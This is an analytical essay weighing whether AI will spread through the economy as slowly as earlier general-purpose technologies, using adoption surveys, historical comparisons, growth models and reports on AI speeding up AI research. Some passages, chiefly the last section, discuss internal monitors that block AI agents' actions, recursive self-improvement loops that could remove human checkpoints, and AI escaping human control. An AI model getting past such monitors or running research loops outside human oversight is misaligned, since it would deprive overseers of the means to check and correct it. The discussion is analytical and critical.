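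European employers remain wary of letting software make important decisions about staff. In a European Commission survey, 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or other software to help manage workers or customers, mostly in a limited and experimental way, and only 2% fully automated decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026).

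Armies have gone further in adopting AI. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system that runs on Palantir's software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026).

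The essay leaves military AI out, so this can't count as a failed prediction. The American armed forces had also been developing Maven since 2017, so its adoption wasn't sudden. But the case shows that the prediction depends on whether the people who choose the tools bear the consequences of a mistake, not only on how serious those consequences are. AI spreads slowly in medicine because a regulator can forbid it, patients can sue and doctors can lose their licences. In a war, the people a mistake would kill have no such power over those who choose the tools, and a commander who waits may lose to one who doesn't.

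### Is deployment the same as diffusion?

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the talk of rapid adoption comes from confusing deployment with use. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how many people use the ability, for how long and for what. For example, very few ChatGPT users had chosen the reasoning models already available to them.

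They were especially annoyed by a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until other people join, they noted, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. Two months was also too short for anyone to have changed how they worked. They added that ChatGPT's growth slowed once curious people had tried it, with the number of users apparently only doubling to 200 million over the following year.

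The last point has not held up, because the early rush did not consist only of people trying AI out of curiosity. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users a month after the guide came out, and 1.2 billion a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels different. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and by then many had practised at work or at a friend's house. Pages loaded so slowly that people used the internet sparingly at first. Now every new AI ability reaches people immediately, and they constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait has probably made diffusion only "slightly faster", because people usually decide not to use the new ability.

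Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed the account of diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* in a long reply. Critics on his side often point out that many doctors and other professionals already use AI. Later statistics support a better argument, that workers don't wait for their employers to adopt it. In the winter of 2025–26, firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. By May, 45% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. The surveys used different methods and were taken a few months apart, but many people are probably using AI at firms whose managers don't know about it or don't count it.

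Cotton workers in 1900 couldn't bring their own electric motors to the mill. If employees can adopt a technology by themselves, a firm's slowness matters less than it did then, and habits can change before anyone has approved a plan. But if employees use the technology secretly, the firm can't reorganise around the time they save, and someone who finishes a report in half the time may just go home earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having a technology and changing because of it therefore still holds, though "slightly faster" seems to understate the speed of the first step.

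### What would count against slow diffusion?

A forecast that something will take decades is hard to refute after four years. When one measure jumps, the forecast's defenders can also point to a deeper one that hasn't. They therefore need to specify which observations would count against the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor chose to measure AI's spread by hours of use. If the share of American work hours in which people use AI keeps growing by the same proportion each year as it has since late 2024, it will reach a quarter in the early 2030s. If it grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will get there around 2040. The data so far fit both paths about equally well. Electric motors took 26 years to provide a quarter of the power driving factory machinery, so the first path would be much faster than electrification and the second only somewhat faster. A share above 10% by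 the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the first path.

A sustained rise in national productivity growth before about 2030 would be stronger evidence, especially if it were largest in the industries that use AI most and researchers could rule out other causes. That has not happened. Industries with more AI have grown more productive, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason, and most executives have not yet seen any effect in their own firms.

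The essay's view would also be hard to defend if whole occupations reorganised within a year or two of AI becoming good enough at the work. This has happened to programming at Anthropic and is probably under way at other software companies. The survey of hours does not yet show it across programming as a whole, and nothing similar has appeared in law, accounting or medicine. Reorganisation in a second occupation would be stronger evidence than further progress in software, because it would show that programming was not a special case.

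In high-stakes work, AI would be spreading faster than these traditions predict if regulators or courts let it make serious decisions on a large scale without years of trials. Utah's acne pilot is a small step in that direction, and military targeting is a larger one, in a field where the usual regulators have no authority.

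## Does the history of earlier technologies justify the forecast about AI?

Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so adoption figures cannot yet show whether its main effects will take decades. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on an inference from history. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that innovation and diffusion fed back into each other over several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and that "we should expect the same to happen with AI". They do not set the argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

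1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy.
2. They took so long because people, organisations and institutions change slowly.
3. AI is similar enough to those technologies for the same cause to operate.
4. We should therefore expect AI to take decades too, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary".

The argument from history depends mostly on the claim that people change slowly. If electricity had spread slowly only because copper was expensive, its history would give us no reason to expect software to spread slowly.

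### How much can the past cases support?

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, but two or three cases cannot establish much by themselves. Laplace's rule of succession, from probability theory, offers a rough estimate: if all *n* cases turned out the same way and we knew nothing else, the chance that the next will too is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For electricity, computers and the internet this is 4 ÷ 5, which leaves one chance in five of an exception. Even that estimate is too favorable to the forecast, because the internet runs on computers and is hardly a separate case, and because people chose these examples knowing how they had turned out.

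We could be more confident in the forecast if we knew what caused the historical delay. Slow human change explains only part of it. Many factory owners were also waiting for cheap power, and farmers in Alabama were waiting for a suitable seed. Faster technical progress would have shortened the delay where people were waiting for a better or cheaper product, but nobody has measured how much of the total delay came from such waiting.

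The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), disputes the similarity because earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. The history of electricity may therefore show that general-purpose technologies take time, but not that AI is one of them. But oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The blogger objects mainly to the word "normal", since a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it.

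### Who has the burden of proof?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the historical pattern "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", which leaves others to show why AI is an exception. This is a sensible way to start a forecast. But oliviahelens argues that someone who always reasoned from the failure of past predictions of upheaval could never accept that any change would be greater than those before it. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording allows for exceptions, but they don't specify in the essay what evidence would be enough.

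*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* suggests that its thesis is "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. The claim is that a long chain of causes connects an improvement in AI to its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. This is hard to deny, but a long chain could take four years or forty. Someone can therefore accept the claim and still reject the forecast that the effects will take decades, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

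The burden of proof also depends on the purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably expect a government to justify restricting what people may do. But if the aim is only to predict what will happen, neither side's forecast should be presumed more likely than the past cases support.

### Could AI do the adapting itself?

AI may be able to provide many of the complementary investments that its adoption requires, because it can write software, draft new procedures, train staff and advise managers. Electric motors could not do this, so people had to redesign factories around them. This is the most direct challenge to the inference from earlier technologies to AI, because someone can accept that adaptation determined the pace of change in the past and still deny that people will have to do all of it this time.

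Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so AI cannot simply read it. They expect that developers will have to learn from experience separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy will limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan gave the example of AI that could produce complicated business software from a written request. Thousands of companies would then have no reason to adapt their work to the same product, so developers would find out what each company or team needed and generate software to suit. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that this change will take decades and has "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement".

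The example is less convincing than it looks, because AI could speed up the slow part, which is finding out what each client needs. A capable AI agent could interview every employee, read the company's files and try out several versions of a program. It could also do this in thousands of companies at once, whereas good consultants are scarce. AI would have more difficulty settling a dispute between two departments or persuading a manager to give up half their staff.

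Some bottlenecks are also beyond a firm's control. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They often find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation delays the rest. In law, where each side tries to outdo the other, higher productivity may only lead to longer arguments.

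How much AI could shorten the delay depends on the size of these parts. Suppose an industry would need 30 years to reorganise: 10 to get reliable products, 12 to develop procedures, software and training, and 8 to change laws and reach agreement. If faster AI progress cuts the wait for products by three quarters but changes nothing else, the total falls to 22.5 years. If AI also cuts the second part by three quarters, the total falls to 13.5. We cannot learn the real proportions for AI from the historical record, because no earlier technology could do this kind of work.

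### Could new firms replace the slow ones?

Old firms may not need to adapt if new ones take their customers. In the cotton industry, for example, nearly all the mills that opened after 1919 used electricity from the start. Young American factories have also coped better with AI than old ones. A firm that starts with AI has no old procedures to unlearn or existing staff to persuade.

The speed of replacement would vary a great deal. If new firms take 3% of the older firms' remaining sales each year, they will have half the market after about 23 years. At 15% a year, it would take them a little over four years. A rate close to 15% is easier to imagine in software or translation than in health care, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and patients' trust.

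Narayanan and Kapoor consider a version of this when they mention "AI organizations", large groups of AI agents that a developer controls and that work alongside ordinary organisations instead of inside them. They oppose such organisations because these would give AI more autonomy and resources. That may be a good reason to forbid them, but it is not a reason to think nobody will build one. The guide acknowledges that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", and here the prediction of slow change partly depends on people following the prescription.

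### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Scott Alexander made a more basic objection in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what it cannot do no longer matter. He was surprised that their essay hardly discussed this possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that they did not think this was where the disagreement lay, and that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement.

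Newer evidence includes Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

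These ratings come from the product they describe, and a count of tasks doesn't show which ones mattered. Narayanan welcomed the figures but warned against reading them as a sign of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. Handing a task to AI is different from automating a whole process, and neither necessarily speeds up research progress. For example, many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan also pointed out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures even though individual scientists produce more. If researchers all rely on similar models, their ideas may become more alike.

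METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether progress had sped up. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

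| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

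Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) called the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and noted that it came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. METR says it took no payment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The finding is still much better evidence than Anthropic's own ratings, because METR drew its own conclusions and disclosed the gaps in the evidence.

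### From faster research to an explosion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what doubling the pace of progress would imply. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.) A model's abilities depend on how much computing power developers use to train it and on how efficient their methods are. If these contributed equally to past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

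Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, research output rises with the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Tripling output without more computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra settled on about ten times, because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

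The tenfold figure depends heavily on these assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, about five times as much labour would triple the output. Cotra warned that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlighted METR's finding that no visible bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration.

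Tom Davidson was less sure in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thought the doubling refuted economists who had expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still become serious later, and some of the recent progress came from training methods that happened to work well. He concluded that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than expected, but that what happens afterwards "could go either way".

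The gains are also uneven. METR had earlier found that the length of task the best models could complete, measured by how long people take to do it, doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, which Kapoor said was no surprise.

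Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. Extrapolations from METR's measurements overestimated the length of tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's models and 41 for Google's. This gap suggests that the messier parts of research still depend on people. It doesn't contradict the doubling at Anthropic, because METR claimed that doubling only for well-specified tasks.

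### Two kinds of growth model

Economists disagree about AI for much the same reason. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. In his calculation, AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of work by value, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that work by 14.4%, the overall saving is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%.

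In this model, AI is one more technology that makes some existing tasks cheaper. The inputs are out of date, since the 23% came from a study of computer vision and AI can now do far more. But even if both the share of work and the saving were three times as large, the gain would be about 6% over ten years, which is impressive but far from explosive growth. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would transform scientific research because he thought this unlikely within ten years.

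Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had examined that possibility in 2017. A simple version of the kind of equation they used is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grows by 4% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 2, technology growth settles at 2% a year.

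If AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, *R* can be replaced by *A*, and the growth rate becomes *c* × *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises as technology advances only if λ is larger than β. The table shows how long each doubling of technology would take if the first took ten years.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 10 years | 7.1 years | 5 years | 3.5 years |
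| λ = 1, β = 1.5 | 10 years | 14.1 years | 20 years | 28.3 years |

Even complete automation of research therefore produces an explosion only if new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Davidson is uncertain largely about whether they will, and about the supply of computing power.

The two kinds of model differ in whether they assume that people remain a necessary and scarce part of the work. If AI takes over only some tasks, the remaining tasks limit the total gain. For example, if people must still do 5% of a research project at their old speed, the whole project cannot go more than 20 times as fast, however quick the AI is. If people become unnecessary, research effort no longer depends on the number of people, and growth may accelerate.

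Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary. They argue that whatever AI automates will become cheap and lose much of its value, while people move to work that AI cannot yet do. Narayanan predicts that even if AI could do every task that someone can specify, people would still handle the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

The history of chess is a reason not to take this for granted. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of people and computers, and maintained for years that such teams could beat the strongest computer. According to oliviahelens, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people add little in chess, but say this is because chess depends on fast calculation, which matters much less in most other work. In reply, oliviahelens points to mathematical proofs,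 where AI has found things that people missed despite having years to think. This is a good counterexample to the explanation based on speed, but proving a theorem is a well-specified task, so success at it doesn't show that AI can decide which problems a research programme should pursue.

### Would bottlenecks outside AI remain?

Faster AI research would not by itself bring faster diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to Alexander is that the bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is knowledge that can be gained only by experimenting on people, from drug trials to economic policy. A better model might choose a more promising drug, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered or developed side effects. Narayanan told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement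 would follow the usual patterns.

This argument is persuasive about drug trials, elections and power station construction, but less so about adaptation that AI could do itself. It also assumes that people will keep the external limits in place. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which is both a claim about the world and a recommendation.

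They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would change little. They probably believe the argument about outside bottlenecks but are not certain of it. They also warned that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because the parts of their worldview depend on one another. By that standard, METR's finding should lower confidence in the forecast, although AI has not yet designed its own successor without people.

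Narayanan has since taken the possibility more seriously. In response to Anthropic's figures, Narayanan wrote that people can stay in control as long as they have enough points at which to check the work, but that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop without people, could undermine that control, and suggested that regulating such loops would be more useful than regulating models by the amount of computing power. The 2025 essay had called the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. By suggesting regulation of how companies develop AI, Narayanan has accepted that development can matter before a product reaches the public.

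### Is the use of history inconsistent?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe partly because there is "no useful reference class", or set of similar past cases. Yet they treat electricity, computers and the internet as a reference class for AI's diffusion. It seems odd that AI should be similar enough to past cases to forecast its diffusion but not to estimate its risk of catastrophe.

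"AI as Normal Technology" could defend using earlier technologies to forecast AI's adoption but not the risk of catastrophe, because a reference class only has to suit a particular question. A hospital can use earlier patients to predict how long someone will take to recover from an operation, even if it has no idea whether that person will be struck by lightning. Researchers have watched people adopt many technologies, learn new skills and rearrange their work, but nobody has observed a machine escaping human control and causing a catastrophe.

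The diffusion forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" also needs less support from history than the forecasts the essay criticises. It gives a median outcome without probabilities, and new adoption data can correct it every few months. The criticised forecasts assign a probability to an event that can happen only once, and governments might use that probability to justify drastic laws.

This defence works well for AI that people choose, buy and learn to use. It is weaker for AI that runs a business or does its own research, because delays usually happen while people adapt, and they would have less adapting to do. Whether electricity is the right comparison depends on whether AI will remain a tool, which the two sides disagree about and the historical cases cannot settle.

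The defence also limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can say about catastrophe. Without a reference class or a reliable theory, nobody can show whether the risk is high or low. They call it "speculative", which leaves both possibilities open. Past technologies can't settle the question, because saying that none of them ever escaped human control again assumes that AI belongs in the same class.

### Harm before a technology spreads

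Even if AI takes fifty years to transform the economy, it could do serious harm long before that. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, when only one country had the technology. This was a deliberate act of war, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude from their analysis, but it shows that a technology's most destructive use can come before the technology is widely adopted.

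AI might cause serious harm even if only a small number of people use it. The most concrete danger, according to oliviahelens, is that AI will help someone design a pathogen, which requires neither a rogue machine nor a transformed economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against this by screening orders for genetic material and controlling access to laboratory equipment. Those defences may work, but their success does not depend on how quickly professions such as accounting adopt AI.

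A company that develops an AI model may also be its first large user. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but Anthropic already deploys Claude to do much of its own research. IT之家 reports that Claude agents made more than a billion decisions inside the company in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Other software flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most serious to people. Most of the blocked actions were probably minor. But these safeguards don't depend on slow adoption elsewhere, and a model that got past them could do damage before any customer had used it.
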